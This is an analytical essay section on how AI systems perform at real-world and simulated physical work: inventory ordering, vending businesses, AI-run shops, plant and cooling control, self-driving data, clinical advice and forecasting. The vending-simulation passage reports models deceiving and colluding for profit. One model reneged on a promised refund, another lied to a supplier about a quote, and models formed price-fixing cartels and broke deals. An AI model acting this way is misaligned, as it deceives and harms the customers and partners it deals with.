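The reported savings imply that the students' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. So GPT-5 mini beat them on average, but its worst game cost more than a typical student game. Every run had the same customers and instructions, so the differences between runs came from the models' own decisions. These differences grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory. Orders varied between runs even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

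Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers didn't make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, and that repeated sampling mostly reproduced the same mistakes. But when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains with random demand, both its average cost and its variation between games fell sharply in the standard game.

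Qwen-3 4B won, with costs 60% lower than GPT-5 mini's, even though it has only 4 billion parameters and is far weaker at programming. Newer generations of models clearly do better, but coding ability is evidently a poor way to choose between models for this job.

### Language models against ordering rules

Outperforming students is a weak test, because many companies already use formulas to calculate recommended orders. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with such a formula on 1,320 simulated products, some with real sales histories. The formula estimates demand from past sales, sets a target for stock on hand and on order, and orders enough to reach the target, with a cap on each order. A score of 1 means serving every customer immediately with no stock left over.

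The formula scored 0.445, and the best model on its own, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.494. Gemini did best, at 0.538, when it saw the formula's recommendation and could override it. Whether language models come out ahead depends on the formula they are compared with. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in September by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, reached 0.631 with a conventional controller that doesn't call a language model while it runs.

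| Products with real sales histories | Standard formula | Gemini alone | Formula, then Gemini | SabreAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive at once | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Orders take four weeks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Orders arrive late or never | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Gemini's advantage over the standard formula was largest when orders went missing, because the formula could not detect the loss. Gemini did worse than the formula when orders took four weeks to arrive, because it tended not to account correctly for orders already on the way. SabreAgent handles both cases with ordinary statistics. It infers from changes in stock whether an order was lost, and it simulates pending deliveries before ordering more.

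The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues designed their controller around the benchmark's cost rules and the language models date from late 2025. Newer models might close the gap, but when the team let a current model adjust SabreAgent's orders during operation, it clearly helped in only one of the six product groups.

Before it starts work, SabreAgent does use a language model, which read product descriptions such as "winter coat", drew a seasonal sales curve for each product, and proposed the type of rule for unreliable deliveries. Together, the curves and the rule type added only about 0.014 to the score. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) has a model write the whole ordering rule. One rule projects how much stock will be left when the next order arrives, then orders more if that projection is uncertain. With a target of 100 units, a projected stock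 of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, it might order 70 units instead of 60.

Writing a rule like this is a software task, so better coding models could improve supply chains without placing orders themselves. The gains would shrink as the rules got close to the best possible. The highest possible score on InventoryBench, the benchmark of 1,320 products, is about 0.87, even for a planner that knows all future demand and deliveries.

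People still improved the results. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, Baek and colleagues found that people who saw the combined recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.534, while the same system alone scored 0.482. When the model decided and people gave general guidance every few weeks, the score was only 0.464. People sometimes spotted lost orders that the model had missed, but they could correct for them only if they made the final ordering decision.

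### A year of simulated vending

Running a shop involves ordering stock, setting prices, and dealing with suppliers and customers over a long period. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run, and some early runs failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not work out how to stock the machine, announced that it had closed the business, and then sent emergency emails about "unauthorized fees" when the daily charge continued.

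The second version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in early 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, but this was in a contest between several machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), so the result can't be added to that series. Models have clearly improved since the early collapses. But doubling the balance doesn't correspond to a fixed change in task length, and profit depends on how many customers the simulator supplies, so these figures can't give a rate to compare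 with the software trend.

Some of the profit came from conduct that a real company could not allow. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and, in Andon Labs' other business simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A real shop would face complaints, lost customers and possibly prosecution, and unless the simulator includes these consequences, its scores will overstate what the same behavior would earn.

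*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison between models and a conventional rule. Each model ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. New stock took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and every visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The rule based its stock targets on the last 30 days of sales, refilled machines weekly and tested small price changes.

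| Who ran the machines | Final net assets (yuan) | Shelf space in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 89% |
| Conventional rule | 211,000 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, and none of the other models ever did. So the best models can already beat a sensible conventional rule at this job, although four recent models could not. The test did not include Anthropic's Fable models, which might also have passed.

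The weaker models made ordinary stock-management mistakes. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek sent someone back to a machine the next day to add four items. GLM tried to hand out more stock than it had, corrected the mistake, and made the same one five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Seasons and stock levels had also changed, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to learn, but there is little sign that months of feedback improved their management.

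Shi and colleagues built the simulator from the sales records of 99 real machines, then tested it against eight weeks of held-back sales data. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. Weekly sales for individual machines were off by 47% on average, compared with 56% for assuming that recent sales would continue. They did not check how simulated customers respond to prices or weather, so a pricing strategy that works in the simulator may not work with real machines.

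### Real shops

Models have also run real shops, beginning with Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The store lost money. Employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed the setup. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop finally made a profit, though people could still manipulate it and it still ran into legal trouble. Because the models and the tools changed together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Futurism reports that the agents running another kiosk, in a newspaper's offices, started with $1,000 and ruined the business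 by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products, set the prices and hired the staff. Employees greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Within two weeks the store had problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. These orders included candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By June, Andon Labs also had agents running a café, where one agent recruited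 the barista, Fortune (2026) reports.

Excess orders drove up costs in the real shops, as they had in the simulated beer game and AutoVend. Other failures came from dealing with people, such as customers who enjoy tricking the shopkeeper and employees who need a workable schedule, and a vending simulator is likely to miss these. Simulated profits are therefore a better guide to how well a model manages stock than to how well it would run a business.

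These shops give a less clear measure of the simulation gap than the heaters did, because the real and simulated businesses sold different things to different people. AutoVend could give a much clearer one, because its simulated machines are copies of real ones. The operator could let GPT-6.1 Sol manage some of the real machines, leave others to the conventional rule, and compare both sets of profits with the simulator's predictions.

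## Systems in service in plants, warehouses and on roads

Some AI systems have run real equipment for years in conditions that simulators model poorly, including worn parts, drifting sensors and bad weather. Engineers trained each of the well-documented plant systems for a single process, and none contains a language model. Self-driving cars provide the longest record of an automated physical task, and the only one here that allows even a rough estimate of the rate of improvement.

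### Two valves in a chemical plant

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by the AI's supplier Yokogawa, describes how an AI took over valve adjustments from operators at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant distills butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID controllers nor more advanced control software had fully solved the problem.

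Yokogawa and ENEOS first built a simulator from plant data and trained a reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. Engineers retrained the resulting controller whenever its behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller moved the valves itself only after that period, and within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off at any time.

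The first autonomous run lasted 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that several operators phoned a colleague during that run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had never thought of. Testing then continued for most of a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. It has now been in service for more than four years.

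The 40% figure comes from the companies and compares the AI with earlier manual operation, so changes in the feedstock or equipment could explain part of it. The run without takeovers is better evidence. At the operators' pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, 35 days would include 3,360 adjustments. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 0.09% per adjustment, if the adjustments are independent. The run is much weaker evidence about rare accidents, since even four years without a model-related problem is compatible with a true rate of 0.75 problems a year.

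Those four years count as a very large number of short tasks under METR's rule, because an adjustment made today depends little on one made last week. The job also provides quick feedback, which many plant decisions lack, because the liquid level soon shows whether an adjustment worked.

Aramco and Yokogawa have since applied the same algorithm to a larger task, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a chemical called amine strips unwanted gases out of natural gas. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reported that several coordinated agents now control the process. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far less manual intervention, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. At Yokkaichi, the operators want to hold the liquid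 level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and to try the method on polymerization, which they expect to be difficult.

Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes Yokogawa's customers using generative AI to sort through plant data, while reinforcement learning handles control at Fadhili.

### Cooling data centers and buildings

From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers and operators entered them by hand, which they found too much work. By 2018 the AI was making the changes itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and discarded any action in which it had low confidence. The local control system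 checked the chosen actions again before carrying them out. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some energy savings for safety.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The baseline was the data centers' own past performance, so the figures don't separate the AI's learning from other changes over the same period.

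A later project used a much better test. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane put a similar AI in charge of the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use of about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings and whether each would break any of the limits on temperatures and flows. The system dropped the combinations that looked unsafe, then usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. It occasionally tried an uncertain option to learn from it.

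The AI and Trane's existing controller ran on alternate days for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as the existing controller.

Alternating the controllers on a fixed schedule removes the confounding that makes plant logs misleading, because the choice of controller no longer depends on how the plant is doing. Energy use can be measured every five minutes, so three months were enough, whereas a test based on plant trips would need years. But the savings were largest in cool weather and at low demand, and the tests ran between seasons, so a full year that included midsummer might show smaller savings.

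The two buildings also show how hard it is to learn without a simulator. The team had less than a year of logs, in which the old controller had nearly always chosen the same settings. The first models trained on these logs often predicted energy use without taking the settings into account. Running the AI produced only about 300 new data points a day, yet the building managers expected it to match the old controller within weeks. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The AI had to stay within 83 limits, many of which the managers had never needed to write down precisely.

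The team did not give the AI control of one decision, the order in which the chillers switch on, because that order can change only every few weeks and choosing it well requires predicting weeks ahead. The AI made the decisions whose effects appeared quickly. One would expect this split given the problem of sparse feedback, and good results on the fast decisions can't be assumed to hold for the slow ones.

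The telecommunications company TELUS later launched a cooling system of this kind in Canada with the Vector Institute, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the evidence from the two buildings as a pair of live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the public sources don't rule out ordinary predictive control.

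None of these plant and cooling projects gives a rate of improvement to compare with the software trend. Each follows one design on its own equipment, and energy savings, unlike task length, have an upper limit.

### Picking and sorting in warehouses

Warehouse robots handle far more objects than any laboratory test does. If Ambi Robotics' figures of 100 million packages and 22 machine-years cover the same work, each machine handled about 520 packages an hour, or one every seven seconds. Rivière and Denain's review gives about 1% as the upper limit on the failure rate for commercial picking. At 520 packages an hour, a 1% rate would mean about five failures an hour per machine.

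That can be good enough in a warehouse, because the robot can often try again and a dropped package rarely hurts anyone. It isn't an intervention rate, though, since only some failures need a person to step in. Humanoids are at a much earlier stage and completed no tasks in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It had driven its first million miles with no one at the wheel by February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the total passed 127 million in September 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with public service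 by September.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| City | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
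| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. San Francisco has the largest percentage reduction mainly because human drivers crash so often there.

Waymo vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

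The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body outside Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. Its analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, so the size of the advantage depends a lot on which crashes are counted. IIHS could not check Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

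These numbers show that the cars are safe, but not how fast they are improving. An earlier Waymo update, at 170 million miles, also reported 82% fewer injury crashes. If the cars had reached a 90% reduction over the next 100 million miles, the overall figure would have risen to about 85%, but it stayed at 82%. The software may still have improved. Waymo kept adding new areas, and almost half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, many of which a car can't avoid if another driver hits it from behind.

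Waymo's mileage doubled in about eight months between September 2025 and June 2026. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months. Both curves measure how many cars Waymo runs and where, although they look similar to METR's on a chart. A company can double its mileage with the same software by buying more cars. Mileage is also an imperfect measure of use, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, as *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports.

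### Tesla's intervention data

Takeovers by a supervising driver are a more direct measure of capability. METR used takeover data from a volunteer tracker to estimate about 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In June 2026, Roth extracted the tracker's newer data for *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. Its main measure is miles per critical disengagement, a takeover that the driver considers necessary for safety.

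| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 0.7 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 0.0 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 0.9 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 1.4 |
| All of version 14 | 1,950 | 0.9 |

That is 3.9 doublings in about four years, or one a year. Roth's own fit, which gives recent versions more weight, has a doubling time of 0.97 years. Driving therefore seems to have improved faster than METR estimated, but only about a third as fast as software at its recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. The gains were very uneven. Versions 11 and 12 performed about the same, but there were 2.3 doublings in the 13 months between version 13.2.9, released in May 2025, and the version 14 average of June 2026.

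The last row is the least reliable. It includes version 14.1, which was released to a small group of early users and briefly showed 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, which Roth attributes to the very small number of drives. Without this row, the series shows nearly a quarter less growth. The mix of roads also affects the figures. In January 2025, when the tracker's combined figures were already in the hundreds of miles, Fortune (2025) reported only 40 miles per critical intervention in cities.

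The sample has deeper problems. Volunteers choose where to use the system and which takeovers to count as critical. Roth found 387 testers, and 76% of the records for version 14 contained no critical disengagement, so a few events determine the result. Only 17 testers had usable data on both versions 13 and 14. Tesla has the records of its whole fleet, but Elon Musk does not share them, as Fortune (2025) noted that July.

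Drivers may also take over less because they have come to trust the car. IIHS warns that supervising an automated car is monotonous and that many drivers rely on it too much. If drivers paid less attention, the tracker's figures would improve even as the roads became more dangerous. In *Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the critic Motorhead (2026) argues from federal crash reports that FSD crashes have grown faster than miles driven. But city driving's share of the miles rose from 36% to 42%, which would increase crashes even if the software had stayed the same.

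Crash counts and anecdotes are weak evidence of how reliable Tesla's driver assistance is. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that July 2026 brought a record 236 crashes with the system in use, four of them fatal, but a growing fleet can set such records without becoming more dangerous per mile. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes one owner's streak. If critical disengagements happened at random, on average once every 1,950 miles, a car would have about one chance in 28,000 of going 20,000 miles without one. Roth puts the number of cars able to run version 14 at about 1.5 million, so if all of them drove that far, about 50 would do so without a critical disengagement.

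Tesla's own collision figures look better. *Article 39*, its case for approval in Europe, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day in the fleet data. The figures also measure the car and its supervising driver together. The comparison with average US drivers is even weaker because government data lack a suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla estimates the split from its own manually driven cars.

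The tracker's figure can be used to compare levels. At an average of 40 miles per hour, 1,950 miles is 49 hours of driving, which METR's formula converts to a horizon of 34 hours. That is close to the horizon of the best software agents, about a working week. But a week of driving, like the valve adjustments at Yokkaichi, is mostly a series of short tasks, so the similar horizons don't count as software capability carrying over to driving. The car also still isn't reliable enough to drive alone, because even if the tracker is right, about one half-hour trip in a hundred includes a critical takeover.

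Tesla has nonetheless run taxis without a safety monitor in the car since January 22, 2026. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, including at least one with an injury. At Waymo's rate, one or two injury crashes would be expected over that distance, so it is too early to compare the two companies on injuries. In five reported crashes, three of them since January, a remote operator was driving the taxi, and in four of the five the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself.

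### Capability and deployment

Slow deployment is weak evidence of slow progress. Suppose a self-driving car starts with 100 miles between critical takeovers, doubles that distance every year, and loses its safety driver once it reaches 48,000 miles between takeovers, Roth's rough estimate of the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. The car would give no driverless rides for nearly nine years, even though it became almost 500 times more reliable over that period. Waymo took eleven years to go from first tests to public service, and ride counts can't show whether its cars improved steadily in that time or went long periods without improving.

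The reliability a machine needs for commercial service depends on how serious its failures are. A sorting robot that fails every 12 minutes can be worth buying, while a car that goes 49 hours between critical takeovers still needs a driver. The robot is in full commercial service because its mistakes have minor consequences, so its commercial use doesn't show which machine is more capable.

Rules and the supply of vehicles also affect when systems are deployed. Tesla had driven more than 793,000 test miles in eight European countries while it was still asking regulators for five exemptions, so the approval date is a poor guide to when the software became able to handle European roads. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If it succeeds, its rides could multiply even if each car drives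 no better than before.

Companies can also use this distinction as an excuse. Tesla correctly points out that, under the standard, FSD's classification as driver assistance reflects who is responsible for the driving, not what the technology can do. But that doesn't mean the software could manage without a driver, and the taxis that needed remote operators suggest that it sometimes can't.

The plant systems succeeded without any help from general models. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed their algorithm in 2018, according to Yokogawa (2022), and Google's AI was already controlling data-center cooling that year. In 2019, the best language model had a software horizon of two seconds. Wider use of such controllers in plants therefore won't be evidence that the software trend carries over.

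Better coding models could still speed up projects like these, since much of the work is engineering, such as building the simulator, cleaning the data and turning the operators' knowledge into precise limits. The joint project at Yokkaichi began in August 2020 and took 17 months to reach autonomous control. If similar projects start to take three or four months, plants will be benefiting from progress in software, after a delay. The six months in which operators checked the AI's recommendations would be harder to shorten, because they had to watch a real column respond.

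## Field decisions made or advised by AI

An adjustment to a distillation column or a cooling plant usually takes effect within minutes or hours. A clinician who sends a patient home, a mechanic who leaves an engine alone or a farmer who plants early has to act on what is known that day, and may wait weeks for the result or never learn it. AI usually advises the person making such a decision rather than deciding alone, so a field trial measures how well the person and the AI work together, which a benchmark score can't show.

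### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice helps people with hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks without instruction from staff. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

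The main outcome was completing a set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit as large as a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterward. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

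AI made a much larger difference when the work was on a screen. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The lower end of the interval for written problems is almost the same as the upper end of the interval for laboratory work. The two studies used different people, tasks and scoring, so the ratio between their results isn't a measure of k, but the benefit was clearly much smaller in the laboratory.

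Some of the loss would probably occur even without physical work, because people fail to get the best out of the models. Zhang found that on written problems, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach it better than reading a description. An experienced technician could recognize a bad answer more easily than a novice, but would also need less help, so it is unclear which would gain more from AI.

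In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how many people would finish and how much AI would help, which is a reason to be cautious about similar guesses for plants.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Kenya, has hosted two large studies of AI advice on the job. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each part in the background, but the officer makes every decision. The model shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

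*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda called patients about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees took part. The physicians saw only the written records, so an officer whom the tool prompted to write fuller notes could have scored better without treating patients any differently.

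A later trial, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval includes no effect. This is weak evidence of a benefit because the estimate changed direction after adjustment. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI patients and only 9% of the others.

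The table shows adjusted odds ratios from this trial. A value above 1 means that the outcome was more common with AI.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
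| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

AI clearly improved the notes, which reviewers can grade for every visit. Its effect on health is much harder to detect because only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, with or without AI. By the method used earlier for plant trips, reliably detecting a 23% reduction in that rate would take more than 13,000 patients per group, nearly three times as many as the trial had. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A power company testing whether AI advice prevents injuries to its repair crews would face the same problem with far fewer cases.

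Korom and colleagues note that the best models now often outperform physicians on medical benchmarks. In the clinics, though, officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts considered the officers' response justified in 28%. In the earlier study, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved in the first month as they would have without it. They left fewer unresolved after Penda added coaching and showed them how they compared with colleagues. A better model might not have helped much with this, so part of the gap between benchmark scores and field results could persist as models improve.

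### Repairing trucks and computers

In March 2020 a large American company gave its truck technicians a tool, not a language model, that predicts engine breakdowns from sensor readings. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, compared several hundred technicians' decisions before and after they got the tool. An alert raised the chance of a repair that week by 18 percentage points, from a usual rate of about 10%, but the overall rates of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly.

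Repair costs seem to have risen over the same period, which could have hidden the tool's effect. Harris and Yellen built a statistical model to separate the two and estimated that the tool saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, mostly by showing technicians which repairs they could skip. When one of two trucks was about to break down, the technicians' chance of correctly ranking it as the more likely to fail rose from about 60% to 70%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions because the company didn't randomize who got the tool. As with precautionary feed cuts in a plant, nobody finds out whether a repaired truck would have broken down without the repair.

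Randomization makes the AI's effect much easier to see. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a purpose-built AI that diagnoses faulty data-center machines and prescribes the first repair. The operators randomly assigned machines to the AI or the existing system of many hundreds of hand-written rules. With the AI, average repair time was 18.3% shorter over 225 repairs of machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, and 16.1% shorter over 2,567 repairs of machines with TPUs, another kind of AI chip. The setting is favorable to AI because the machines are standardized and tests can show whether a repair worked.

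There is much less evidence about language models that advise people on repairs. PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* reports from a Google study that mechanics and technicians already photograph faulty equipment and ask AI what is wrong, but usage figures don't show whether the repairs succeed. The trials are very small. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had 12 participants do hands-on tasks without help, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) had eight people assemble and dismantle a product with different amounts of guidance. In both, participants repeated the same work under each condition, so any improvement could have come from practice rather than the advice. For *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three equipment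 users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an assistant's answers to six questions but did not carry out any repairs.

Written tests can't show whether repair advice works on the actual device. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) grades models' answers to real owners' questions, and explains that repair advice has to account for tools, risks and the order of steps. But a plausible answer may still fail if the device has a second fault that the owner didn't mention.

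### Farms and emergencies

Farming will soon have better evidence. Researchers have registered three large randomized trials of AI advice for small farmers:

- *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 villages in Kenya and will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income.
- *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs from June 2026 to the end of 2027.
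- *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in Nigeria and will measure fertilizer use, yields and profit.

None of the trials appears to have published results on yields yet. The Ethiopian trial is long enough that the length of software tasks AI can complete could double about five times before it ends, so its result will describe an old model unless the developers update it. If they do, the result won't show which version helped.

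Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of AI advice in disaster response, firefighting, restoring power after a storm or a real plant emergency, where mistakes do the most harm and each person has the least practice. Nobody seems to have repeated a field trial with a newer model either. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o. These studies give some idea of how much AI helped at one date, but they don't show a rate of improvement to compare with the one for software.

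### Forecasting as a test of delayed feedback

Forecasting tournaments do provide a series of results over time, and their outcomes are also delayed. On the platform Metaculus, AI bots and professional forecasters estimate the probability of the same events, such as OpenAI filing to go public by a given date. Metaculus then compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well.

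| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points on a yes-or-no question means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did (e^0.20). By summer 2026, the ratio was 1.003. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be slightly better. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

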